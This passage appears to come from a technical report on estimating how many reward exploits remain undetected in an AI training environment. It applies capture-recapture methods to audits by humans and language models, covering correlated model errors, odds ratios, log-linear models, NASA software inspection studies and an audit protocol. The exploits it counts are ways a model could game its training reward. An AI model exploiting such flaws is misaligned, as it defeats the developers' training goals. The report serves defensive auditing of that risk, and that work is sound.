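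Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but only by 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on another. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points.

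A shared prompt can also push two auditors towards the same exploits. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had models review short programs, some with faults that the visible tests didn't catch. Adding one sentence that told the reviewing model to look for what those tests missed raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. The model also flagged more correct programs, though that increase may be due to chance. Two auditors given this sentence would probably have more finds in common.

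Auditors may also draw on the same public list of exploits. In the earlier example, the humans found 24 exploits, the model found 30 and they shared 12. Suppose both took eight of those 12 from such a list. These eight matches are no evidence that either search was thorough. Without them, the humans have 16 exploits and the model has 22, with four in common, which gives an estimate of 88. Adding the eight back makes 96, compared with the original estimate of 60. A developer can make this correction if she knows which exploits were public and which auditors had been exposed to them, but exposure is hard to establish for a model whose training data is secret.

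Negative dependence usually comes from dividing up the work or telling one auditor to avoid exploits already found. Positive and negative dependence can cancel out, so an accurate estimate doesn't show that the auditors were independent.

### How much dependence changes the estimate

The *odds ratio* measures how strongly two auditors' finds are related. The odds that the model finds an exploit are the number it found divided by the number it missed. Among the humans' 24 exploits, it found 12 and missed 12, so the odds are 1. Among the exploits the humans missed, it found 18 and missed an unknown number, x, so the odds are 18/x. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or x/18. If the auditors are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and x is 18, as before. For any other odds ratio:

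missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by humans × found only by model) / found by both

The number of missed exploits is therefore directly proportional to the odds ratio:

| Odds ratio | Share of the humans' finds that the model found | Share of the humans' misses that the model found | Missed by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 9 | 51 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 18 | 60 |
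| 1.5 | 50% | 40% | 27 | 69 |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 36 | 78 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 54 | 96 |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 90 | 132 |
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 180 | 222 |

An odds ratio of 3 raises the number of missed exploits from 18 to 54, the same increase the public list caused. The auditors don't have to be very similar to produce this ratio. It arises if the model finds half of the exploits the humans found and a quarter of those they missed. Unequal catchability alone can have a larger effect. The earlier environment with 20 easy and 80 hard exploits has an odds ratio of about 14.

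The developer can't tell from two audits which row is right, so she has to choose a range of odds ratios on other grounds. She should also allow for chance. Assuming independence, the logarithmic interval for the original example was 49 to 84 exploits. If the odds ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the interval widens to about 49 to 169.

### Evidence from models that make the same errors

There seem to be no published odds ratios for exploit-seeking models, but several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time,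 compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures. Newer models may therefore be more alike than the ones in the study.

Random guessing is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from other models' answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more often than would be expected by chance after this correction. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their texts. The excess agreement was about half as large for the least similar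 pairs as for the most similar ones. Differences in what the texts meant did not predict the excess agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found in an exploratory check that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected.

Language models also make correlated errors in numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions had less influence. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than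 between other models.

Hirsch and colleagues used five models to classify about 65,000 software packages by whether they involved cryptography, then counted how many of the five models labeled each package as cryptographic. These counts varied about 3.1 times as much as they would have if the models' classifications had been independent. Dividing five by 3.1 gives 1.6, so they concluded that, because of the correlation, the five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations.

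That figure overstates how dependent the models are, because the formula treats agreement on correct answers as a sign of shared bias. Five perfect models would always vote the same way, and the formula would count them as one. The result is a reasonable basis for doubting that five models amount to five independent auditors, but a developer shouldn't use 1.6 to correct an overlap estimate.

More generally, shared errors and shared finds are different measurements. The 60 per cent from Kim and colleagues is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. But there is only one way to miss an exploit. The odds ratio depends on how often both auditors miss the same exploit, compared with how often each misses one that the other finds. Two models could miss exploits independently even if they always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

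Shared errors matter more directly for false finds. Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, in some cases more so for models from its own company. The risk of shared false finds may therefore be greatest when the judge is related to both auditors.

### Evidence from shared finds

Studies of code review and bug finding come closer to what an exploit audit measures. In Dong's main test, the auditing model flagged 10.7 per cent of 110 faulty programs on a single reading. If every program had been equally easy to flag, eight independent readings would have flagged about 60 per cent. They flagged only 30 per cent because the model often flagged the same programs. Adding two other model families and 12 more readings raised the figure to 48 per cent, but these auditors also flagged 36 per cent of the correct programs.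 After 40 readings by six families, 32 faulty programs remained unflagged. Developers shouldn't treat repeated runs of one model as separate auditors, and even several families can miss the same faults.

The evidence on whether using different models helps is mixed. In *HoF-Bench*, one attempt by each of the four leading models would find an expected 68 of 95 known vulnerabilities, while four attempts by the best model found 65. The gain is small, but the other three models were weaker, so they must have found some vulnerabilities that the best one tended to miss. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), 24 configurations of models each scanned software twice and together found 265 confirmed causes of security flaws. The best configuration found 160, but only 38 of the 265 were unique to one model.

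Models resemble each other more than they resemble people in the bugs they find. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 software projects and compared the bugs they reported with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The models all reported similar types of bug, with more mistakes in arithmetic and comparisons than the maintainers fixed and fewer failures to handle some kinds of input. Even within the same type of bug, runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. This figure isn't an odds ratio, and the fixes aren't the results of an audit, because maintainers choose which bugs to fix. But two runs of one model would probably produce a much lower estimate of the remaining exploits than a model and a person would.

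In one experiment, Dong inserted faults into 140 data items and had two very different auditors check them, a program that tested the data against its documentation and a language model. The program flagged 92 faulty items and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so both flagged 45 of the same items. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 133, close to the true total of 140. Because that total is known, we can also calculate the odds ratio, which is only about 1.3. This is encouraging for audits that combine different methods, but it is one experiment, and real exploits may vary more than inserted faults in how easy they are to find.

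### Three auditors and the log-linear model

When the true total is unknown, a third auditor provides some information about dependence. Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, asked four experienced people and two models, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find usability defects in 16 screenshots of a prototype hospital application. After removing false and duplicate reports, the researchers had 127 different defects. The four people together found 72, Gemini found 55 and ChatGPT found 52.

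The humans shared 20 defects with Gemini, 24 with ChatGPT and 33 with at least one of the two, so all three must have found 11 (20 + 24 − 33). The other counts follow in the same way:

| Who found the defect | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Humans, Gemini and ChatGPT | 11 |
| Humans and Gemini | 9 |
| Humans and ChatGPT | 13 |
| Gemini and ChatGPT | 8 |
| Only humans | 39 |
| Only Gemini | 27 |
| Only ChatGPT | 20 |
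| Nobody | ? |

These counts add up to 127 and mean that the two models shared 19 defects. Another table in the paper gives 18, which would make little difference to the results.

Comparing two lists at a time gives an estimated total of 198 for the humans and Gemini, 156 for the humans and ChatGPT, and about 150 for the two models. All three estimates assume that the auditors find exploits independently. In a *log-linear model*, which can allow for dependence, the logarithm of each expected count is the sum of a constant, a term for each auditor, a term for each pair of auditors and a term for all three together. The pair terms account for two auditors sharing more or fewer finds than they would if they were independent.

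That makes eight terms, but there are only seven counts. Analysts usually set the term for all three auditors to zero, and often leave out some of the pair terms as well. The usability data give very different totals depending on which pairs the model allows to be dependent:

| Pairs allowed to be dependent | Missed by everyone | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 181 |
| Gemini and ChatGPT | 65 | 192 |
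| Humans and ChatGPT; Gemini and ChatGPT | 117 | 244 |
| All three pairs | 248 | 375 |

The other four combinations give totals between 174 and 196. With all three pair terms, the estimate has a simple formula:

missed by everyone = (found by all three × product of the three "only" counts) / product of the three counts for exactly two finders

= (11 × 39 × 27 × 20) / (9 × 13 × 8) ≈ 248

The total of 375 is very uncertain because several of the counts are small, and its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 190 to 1,150. A standard statistical test doesn't reject the model that gives 244 or the one that gives 192, though it comes close to rejecting the second.

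Choosing the model that best balances fit and simplicity doesn't solve the problem. In *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) tested a common way of choosing the model on simulated data, and the resulting 95 per cent intervals contained the true total at most about 80 per cent of the time. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* describes a simulation with growing dependence and variation in catchability, in which none of the five estimators tested was unbiased in every scenario.

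### The assumption that no test can check

Even with unlimited data, the total of 375 would depend on the assumption that the three-auditor term is zero. Among the 72 defects the humans found, both models found 11, only Gemini found nine, only ChatGPT found 13 and neither found 39. The models' odds ratio for these defects is therefore (11 × 39) / (9 × 13), or about 3.7. Setting the three-auditor term to zero assumes that the odds ratio is the same for the defects the humans missed. No test can check this, because calculating that odds ratio requires the number of defects that all three auditors missed, which is unknown.

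The estimate changes greatly if the assumption is wrong:

| Models' odds ratio for defects the humans missed | Missed by everyone | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 195 |
| 2 | 135 | 262 |
| 3.7 | 248 | 375 |
| 5 | 338 | 465 |
| 7.3 | 495 | 622 |

The odds ratio could be higher for the defects the humans missed, because training may have taught both models to look for something that people tend to ignore. But it could also be lower. The humans probably found most of the easy defects, so the remaining ones may differ less in difficulty, which would remove one reason for the models to find the same ones. The study can't show whether the ratio is higher or lower, because nobody knows how many defects the prototype has.

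*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that adding more lists doesn't remove the problem. Estimating how many people or exploits are on none of the lists always requires an assumption about how the missing ones relate to those that were found. As in Link's examples, different assumptions can fit the data equally well but give very different totals.

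Their example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999. Four lists together contain 4,400 different victims. The original analysis set the term for all four lists to zero, which gives a total of 16,941. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to assume that two of the lists, both based on interviews with refugees, are independent. The total is then the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from those two lists, 9,691. They chose this pair because the organisations had covered similar areas and made no obvious effort to include or exclude each other's witnesses.

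They acknowledge that these two lists may still be positively dependent. An odds ratio of about 1.4 would raise their estimate to 12,942, and one of about 2 would raise it to the original figure. But a reader can at least judge whether two lists are likely to be independent. With four lists, setting the highest term to zero means assuming that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, which is much harder to judge. For the same reason, a developer with four auditors might do better to use the two that seem most likely to be independent than to fit a complicated model to all four.

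Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing any estimate if no assumption is justified. That advice is sensible for a single figure, but a developer who can defend limits on the odds ratio can still report a range.

### Ranges that allow for dependence

Sun and colleagues developed a method for this. The analyst sets the lowest and highest plausible odds ratios for some or all pairs of lists. Each of these pairs then gives a range of possible totals. The true total must lie in all of these ranges, so a third list can narrow the result. The method also widens the final interval to allow for chance.

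Suppose that, across all the defects in the usability data, each pair among the humans, Gemini and ChatGPT has an odds ratio between 1 and 3. Without allowing for chance, the total is then at least 198, based on the humans and Gemini, and at most 268, based on the humans and ChatGPT. The log-linear estimate of 375 is above this range because it requires an odds ratio of about 4.9 between the humans and ChatGPT, and about 4.6 between the two models.

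The ranges can also contradict each other, which shows that the limits are wrong. Sun and colleagues estimated how many people inject drugs in Brussels from a fieldwork survey, the records of two treatment centres and the records of a shelter. The lists contained 306 different people, and log-linear models gave totals from 370 to 880. The researchers expected positive dependence between the lists, partly because the fieldwork began with people chosen by treatment centres or needle exchanges. Assuming an odds ratio between 1 and 3 for every pair of lists, they calculated a 95 per cent interval of 425 to 617.

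But those limits don't fit the raw counts. If the odds ratio between the fieldwork and treatment lists is at least 1, there are at least 553 people. If the odds ratio between the fieldwork and shelter lists is at most 3, there are at most 409. The two ranges overlap only if the upper limit is at least 5.1. The method produced an interval from the narrower limits only because it allows for chance. With an upper limit of 10, the interval is 454 to 1,284, which is less impressive but more credible. A developer with three auditors can make the same check before relying on her limits.

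### When the estimate is a lower bound

A developer may be unable to justify an upper limit on the odds ratio but still have good reason to believe that it is at least 1. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that an odds ratio of at least 1 is enough to give a lower bound on the number of exploits missed. They study AI agents that select items for a human expert to judge, but the result applies equally to auditors and exploits.

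The proof uses the four cells of the two-auditor table. Under positive dependence, the number found by both times the number found by neither must be at least as large as the product of the two "only" counts. Dividing by the number found by both gives:

missed by both ≥ (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

The right-hand side is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the missed exploits. In the original example, if the two auditors are positively dependent, at least 18 exploits remain, ignoring chance variation. Any larger number is also consistent with the data, so the overlap can't provide an upper bound. Positive dependence also allows for any number of exploits that no auditor could ever find.

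With three or more auditors, Chang and Zhang apply the rule to two auditors at a time, counting only items that all the others missed. They can also compare groups of auditors, and they take the largest result as the bound. In their invented example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of these. Of the accepted papers, 30 were selected by each reviewer alone, six by each pair but not the third reviewer, and 12 by all three. Among the papers the third reviewer missed, any two reviewers therefore selected 30 each on their own and six in common. This means that all three missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, and so found at most 44 per cent of the total.

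This is a much stronger result than comparing two reviewers' complete lists gives. Each list has 54 accepted papers and any two share 18, so the estimated total is 162, with only 42 missed. The log-linear model with all three pair terms overestimates instead, giving 1,500 missed papers when the reviewers left only 800 unselected. Its assumption about all three reviewers must be false here, even though the model fits the seven counts perfectly.

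For the usability data, the largest bound comes from comparing the humans with Gemini after leaving out everything ChatGPT found. This gives 39 × 27 / 9 = 117 missed defects, for a total of at least 244. But Chang and Zhang's theorem assumes unlimited data, and this bound depends on nine shared defects, so chance alone gives it a range of about 50 to 265. Choosing the largest of several uncertain bounds also tends to make the result too high. A developer with counts this small should treat such a bound as a rough estimate, not a guaranteed minimum.

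The bound is most credible when all the auditors find roughly the same exploits easy. Chang and Zhang show that it holds if each exploit has a single level of findability, every auditor is at least as likely to find an exploit with a higher level as one with a lower level, and the auditors are otherwise independent. The auditors can differ in overall skill.

Auditors who specialize in different areas can break this condition. Suppose an environment has 30 exploits in its test suite and 30 in its judging model. Human auditors find 20 of the test suite exploits and four of the judging model exploits, while an auditing model finds four and 20. If their searches are independent within each area, they will share about 5.3 exploits on average. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is then 24 × 24 / 5.3, or about 108, although there are only 60 exploits. The odds ratio is about 0.27, so the estimate is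 not a lower bound.

Chang and Zhang recommend applying the bound separately within each area where positive dependence is plausible. In this example, doing so gives the correct total of 30 for each area. But the auditors would have only two or three exploits in common in each area, so the developer would need more thorough searches before she could rely on either estimate.

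## How accurate the estimates were in software inspection

Software inspection is the closest researchers have come to testing these estimates on something like reward exploits. In an experiment, they know how many defects a document contains, so they can compare each estimate with the true number.

When Eick and colleagues first applied the method to design inspections, they didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but people who have all missed the same defects may well accept an estimate that leaves them out. An older approach, from 1972, was to plant artificial defects in a program and see what share of them the testers found. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If so, the testing looks more thorough than it was, and the estimate of real defects is too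 low.

### Inspections at NASA

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reported the first comparison on real software documents. A longer 2001 report by Briand and colleagues extends it. Both use experiments from 1994 and 1995 in which software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center searched requirements documents for defects. Each of the four documents had two versions, with 15 to 29 known defects per version. The defects were real mistakes from writing the documents or from later development, which the researchers had put back in. Six to eight people read each version.

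The researchers then formed every possible team from the people who had read the same version, and calculated an estimate from each team's lists. Six readers, for example, make 15 pairs. This produced hundreds of teams, but because the teams shared members, they provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate inspections would.

The measure of accuracy was the relative error, which is the estimate minus the true number, divided by the true number. The researchers considered a typical error of more than 20 per cent in either direction too large to be practical. These were the median errors for small teams:

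| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0 (nothing varies) | 36% too low | 28% too low |
| Mt (inspectors differ) | 45% too low | 34% too low |
| Jackknife (defects differ) | 52% too low | 28% too low |

With two inspectors, the Mt estimate is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, so the basic method typically gave just over half of the true number. M0 probably did better by luck, because treating two unequal inspectors as equal always raises the estimate, and here that offset part of the underestimate.

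The jackknife's 52 per cent is not quite comparable with the other two figures. In 27 of the 139 pairs, the inspectors found no defects in common, so M0 and Mt gave no estimate and their medians exclude these pairs. The jackknife's median includes them.

Estimates were much more accurate with larger teams. With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow some defects to be harder to find had median errors of 5 to 16 per cent. Most estimators improved little beyond four inspectors. Briand and colleagues therefore advise against using the method with fewer than four unless it has already worked well in a particular setting, though they mention another study in which some estimators worked reasonably well with three. Wildlife handbooks recommend at least five trapping occasions, and preferably seven or ten, but give no quantitative evidence for those numbers.

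An error of 20 per cent in the estimated total means a larger percentage error in the number of defects remaining. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the inspectors have found 20, and the estimated total is 24. That total is 20 per cent too low, but the estimate of remaining defects is four instead of ten, which is 60 per cent too low.

Large teams can also miss many defects. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* lists how many defects each group found in the same experiments. Six people reading one NASA specification found only 6 of its 18 defects between them. Seven people reading the revised version found all 15 of its defects.

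The number of defects affected accuracy less than the number of inspectors did. Briand and colleagues took random subsets of each document's defects, from 6 to 24 at a time, and found that the median error improved little beyond 12 defects. This is encouraging for audits of environments with only a few dozen exploits. With fewer than 12 defects and four inspectors, Chao's estimator produced no estimate about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the jackknife.

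### Estimates that are wildly wrong

Individual estimates can be very wrong even when the median is good. The worst estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number, and even with four inspectors an estimate could be four times too high. Chao's estimators were especially prone to such errors. Padberg objects that users can't tell from the result whether a particular estimate is an outlier. As a rough check, Briand and colleagues suggest distrusting a Chao estimate that is more than about 50 per cent above the others.

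In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (1998), Briand, El Emam and Freimut tried to avoid outliers by sometimes using the detection profile method instead of capture-recapture. This method sorts the defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a falling curve to those counts, and extends the curve until it drops below half an inspector. The number of defects at that point is the estimated total.

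This method also has outliers. In one inspection, the team found 13 of 15 defects, each at least twice, but the curve fell so slowly that it predicted about 28. The researchers added rules for using a straight line when a curve is unsuitable, and a procedure for choosing between this method and capture-recapture. On four versions of the NASA specifications, the procedure was about as accurate as either method alone and produced no extreme errors. This result is encouraging, but the test was small because it covered only two documents and their revisions.

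### Correcting for past errors

Scaling up the estimates could help if they are usually too low by a similar amount. Briand and colleagues tried this by correcting each document's estimates with the median error from the other documents. The typical error across all documents fell to nearly zero, but for individual documents, estimates that had been far too low were still more than 20 per cent too low, and estimates that had been roughly right became much too high.

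Correcting the jackknife estimates from two inspectors meant roughly doubling them, which also nearly quadrupled their variance. A developer who used the error measured on earlier environments to correct a new estimate would face the same problem, since she wants to know about that one environment and not the average.

Padberg uses past inspections differently. His method records what share of the defects each past team found and how much its members differed. For a new inspection, it gives the range of defect totals that would make the result resemble the most common past results. On half of the NASA data, the average error was 6.6 per cent. On the other half, the method indicated low confidence, and Padberg discarded the estimates.

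Knowing when to discard an estimate is useful, but the test may make the method look more accurate than it is. Padberg left out one of 16 inspections at a time, but the 16 covered only four documents, so the remaining data still included other inspections of the same document. To use the method for exploits, a developer would also need past environments whose exploits she had later counted almost completely.

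Two studies found that a correction based on experience can improve the estimates. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) applied the filters described earlier to a document with language errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (Runeson and Wohlin, 1998) also got better results with a similar method on C programs.

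But the uncorrected estimates for the C programs were consistently too high, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects. A correction learned from the language document would have made them worse. Assuming that an overlap estimate is always too low is therefore risky, particularly when the auditors may have found almost everything.

### Two inspectors and one decision

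El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reached a more favourable conclusion about small teams, mainly because they judged success differently. They argue that a project manager only needs to decide whether to inspect the document again. She can do that without knowing the exact number of defects, by setting a target for the share of defects an inspection should find.

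An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. In the earlier case, the inspectors found 20 of 30 defects, or 67 per cent, but the estimated total of 24 makes this look like 83 per cent. If the target is 57 per cent, passing the document is correct because both figures are above it.

The researchers simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 conditions. Every document had 30 defects, but the conditions differed in how many defects were hard to find, how hard they were and how skilled the two inspectors were. The targets were 57 per cent, the average for code inspections in an earlier literature review, and 70 per cent. Of the six estimators, Chapman's formula performed best and was the only one that always produced an estimate.

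The jackknife was useless for this decision at the 57 per cent target because every document passed. With two inspectors, its estimate can't exceed one and a half times the number of defects found, so the estimated share found is always at least two-thirds.

The table shows Chapman's results in four of the conditions, all with two equally good inspectors. The percentages in the first column are each inspector's chance of finding a defect:

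| The 30 defects | Share the pair finds | Median error | Right decision, 57% target | Right decision, 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy (72%) | 92% | None | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 medium (32%) | 54% | 13% too low | 43% | 67% |
| 20 easy (72%), 10 hard (8%) | 67% | 27% too low | 95% | 38% |
| 10 easy (72%), 20 hard (8%) | 41% | 53% too low | 2% | 6% |

The last row shows why unequal catchability is dangerous. The two inspectors find about 12 of the 30 defects, most of them easy, and the estimated total is about 14. By that estimate, they have found nearly nine-tenths of the defects, so they almost always pass the document even though most of its defects remain. The error is close to the 51 per cent that the formula N / (1 + CV²) predicts.

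El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's formula because it usually beats the normal practice of never inspecting a document again. When their published results are averaged over the 48 conditions, the formula gives the right decision 47 per cent of the time for the lower target and 57 per cent for the higher one. Never inspecting again would be right about 24 and 10 per cent of the time, but always inspecting again would do better than both, at about 76 and 90 per cent. These averages depend on the mix of conditions, many of which involve weak teams, and they ignore the cost of extra inspections. Still, if another audit costs little compared with a spoiled training run, a developer may do better to run a third audit than to rely on an estimate from the first two.

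The researchers acknowledge that accuracy is often below 70 per cent, and they find it unsatisfying that decisions are correct partly because the estimates are biased and scattered. They attribute their disagreement with the 1997 NASA study to having tested many more conditions. But their relative errors were often just as bad, and they say a reader who looked only at those errors could conclude that the method doesn't work with two inspectors. Whether researchers judge the estimate itself or the decision based on it seems to explain more of the disagreement than the number of conditions does.

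In their simulations with 30 easy defects, one excellent inspector and one very poor one, Chapman's median estimate was 10 per cent too low. M0, which assumes that the two inspectors are equally good, was 143 per cent too high. Chao's estimator for Mh was 343 per cent too high, partly because the simulations appear, from their results, to have used a version of the formula without the factor (t − 1)/t. With two inspectors, leaving out this factor doubles the estimated number of missed defects. M0 and Chao's estimator are therefore poor choices for a developer who compares audits by a strong model and a weak one.

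### Disagreement over the best estimator

Most evaluations in the method's first decade in software recommended the jackknife, but there was little experience of using it in real projects. Vander Wiel and Votta, however, found that the maximum likelihood estimate for Mt, a model that assumes all faults are equally easy to find, generally did better than the jackknife in simulations of five inspectors and 100 faults. They reported that the jackknife severely overestimated the total number of faults, which it did not do at NASA.

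Both results could be right, because the jackknife's error depends on how hard the faults are to find. Suppose there are 100 faults and each of five inspectors has a 0.3 probability of finding any given one. The first-order jackknife then gives an estimate of about 112 faults on average. If the probability is 0.1, the average estimate is about 67. Briand and colleagues suggest that real inspections of documents with few defects also break the assumptions more severely than the simulations did.

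Later studies found that sample-coverage estimators suited software inspection better than the jackknife. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates produced* (2008) reached this conclusion using data from 73 inspectors, much more data than the NASA studies had. Saxena's *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors on the Software* (2012) reached the same conclusion with varying numbers and types of inspectors, and also found that these estimators needed the fewest inspectors to be accurate.

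It is less clear whether an estimator needs to allow for differences between inspectors as well as between defects. Briand and colleagues found that allowing for differences between inspectors added little once they had allowed for differences between defects. But the NASA inspectors were all professionals, and the researchers warn that the result might not hold for a mix of experienced and inexperienced people.

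Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, also found no significant improvement from allowing for both. They used requirements documents with naturally occurring defects from a university project course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

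The "true" count of natural defects leaves out any that nobody noticed. An estimate that seems somewhat too high may therefore be more accurate than it seems, and one that seems too low may be even further off.

There is less evidence on whether the confidence intervals around these estimates are reliable. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, note that most of the research had examined only point estimates, although intervals are more informative.

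A much simpler method, asking auditors how effective their own searches were, may also work. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a study in which professional inspectors estimated the effectiveness of their own inspections with a median error of zero. Individual estimates can still be far off when the median is right, and it's unclear whether exploit-seeking models could judge their own searches as accurately. But it would take little effort to ask each auditor before comparing the lists.

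### Whether the results apply to reward exploits

In some ways, reward exploits should be easier to count than document defects. Each NASA inspector spent about two hours on a document, so a team of five used about ten hours of professional time. A developer can have many models search copies of an environment for exploits much more cheaply. She can also check an exploit by running it, while people may reasonably disagree about whether a sentence in a requirements document is ambiguous. The inspection results are also probably a better guide to a single environment than wildlife simulations with hundreds of animals, because the documents had only 15 to 29 defects.

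The NASA teams consisted of different people, so the advice to use at least four inspectors applies to four different auditors, not four runs of one model. Even four different models may be too few if they tend to miss the same exploits, and the inspection studies can't be used to work out how many models would be equivalent to four human inspectors.

The gap between older and newer Claude models in the audits described earlier suggests that auditors may also differ more in ability than the NASA inspectors did. That weakens the case for the jackknife, which assumes that all auditors are about equally good.

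Exploits probably also vary more in difficulty, especially after repairs have closed most of those that blind auditors can find. If some exploits are easy for blind auditors to find and others are nearly hidden, the most relevant simulation is the one with 10 easy and 20 hard defects. In that simulation, Chapman's formula gave an estimate of less than half the true total and almost always led to the wrong decision.

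The researchers could only put back defects that somebody had already found, so the NASA documents could not include the most difficult cases. Their error figures therefore do not cover defects that were missed by every reader and at every later stage of development. The equivalent reward exploit is one that no auditor finds and that first appears when a model happens to use it during training.

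## Planning the audits and reporting the result

The usefulness of an overlap estimate depends largely on decisions the developer makes before the first audit. Once auditors have read each other's notes, or someone has patched half of the exploits, no formula can recover what an independent second search would have found with every exploit still in place.

### A protocol for one environment

Nobody has tested this protocol as a whole on reward exploits. Each step guards against an error that researchers have encountered in wildlife counts, disease records, software inspections or exploit audits.

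1. Make any planned broad repairs, then freeze the environment and give every auditor an identical copy. If exploits appear or disappear between audits, the estimate may not describe any version that ever existed.
2. Write down what counts as one exploit, which lists the estimate will compare and what range of odds ratios seems plausible. All of these change the answer, so a developer who settles them afterwards can steer the total without meaning to.
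3. Choose at least four auditors, and vary their kind and model family. Similar auditors tend to miss the same exploits, which makes the estimate too low. At least two should be able to read the verifier's code.
4. Keep the auditors apart, with no shared notes, prompts or lists of known exploits. Matches that come from a common source aren't evidence of a thorough search.
5. Ask every auditor to search the whole environment. Dividing it up is efficient, but it shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high.
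6. Fix each auditor's effort and access in advance, and have them all keep searching after their first success. An auditor who stops at one exploit produces a list of one, as a training run often does.
7. Log every attempt and every finder of every exploit, including repeat finds. The estimate needs to know who found what, and a merged list doesn't show it.
8. Start repairs only when all the audits are over, because an auditor can't rediscover an exploit that no longer works.

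The log needs to keep exploits that only one auditor reported. Chang and Zhang advise letting agents nominate items separately and judging everything that any of them nominated, because a cut-off on a combined score can leave some nominations unjudged. If a developer with two auditors confirmed only the exploits that both had reported, she would discard every exploit that only one had found, and the formula would then give zero as the number missed.

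Step 2 has a parallel in the theory of random audits. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves guarantees about how many relevant items a search has missed. The guarantees hold only if the analyst chooses the audit rule before looking at the results.

If training is about to start and repairs can't wait, the developer can patch the training copy immediately and let the remaining auditors search an unpatched copy.

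### When someone has already made repairs between audits

Sometimes the audits have already taken place, and the exploits found in each were repaired before the next. The lists then have no overlap, however thorough the auditors were, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is useless. Biologists face the same situation when they remove the animals they catch from the study area. *Removal modelling in ecology* (Rodriguez de Rivera and McCrea, 2021) describes removal as capture-recapture with no chance of recapture. A removal estimate uses the fall in the number of finds from one audit to the next instead of the overlap.

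Suppose each round finds the same share, p, of the exploits still present. The first round should find p × N, and the second should find p × (N − p × N). If C1 and C2 are the numbers actually found, then:

p = (C1 − C2) / C1

N = C1² / (C1 − C2)

For example, suppose the first round finds 30 exploits, the developer repairs them all, and an equally thorough second round finds 15. The estimated total is 30² / (30 − 15) = 60 exploits. The two rounds have found 45 of them, so about 15 remain.

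The drop of 15 substitutes for the overlap. Two equally good, independent auditors searching unpatched copies would each have found 30 exploits, with about 15 in common. Patching hides those shared exploits from the second auditor, so she finds about 15 fewer.

But a fall is a less precise measure than an overlap. Lockwood and Schneider (2000), in *Stream Fish Population Estimates by Mark-and-Recapture and Depletion Methods*, give the variance:

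variance = C1² × C2² × (C1 + C2) / (C1 − C2)⁴

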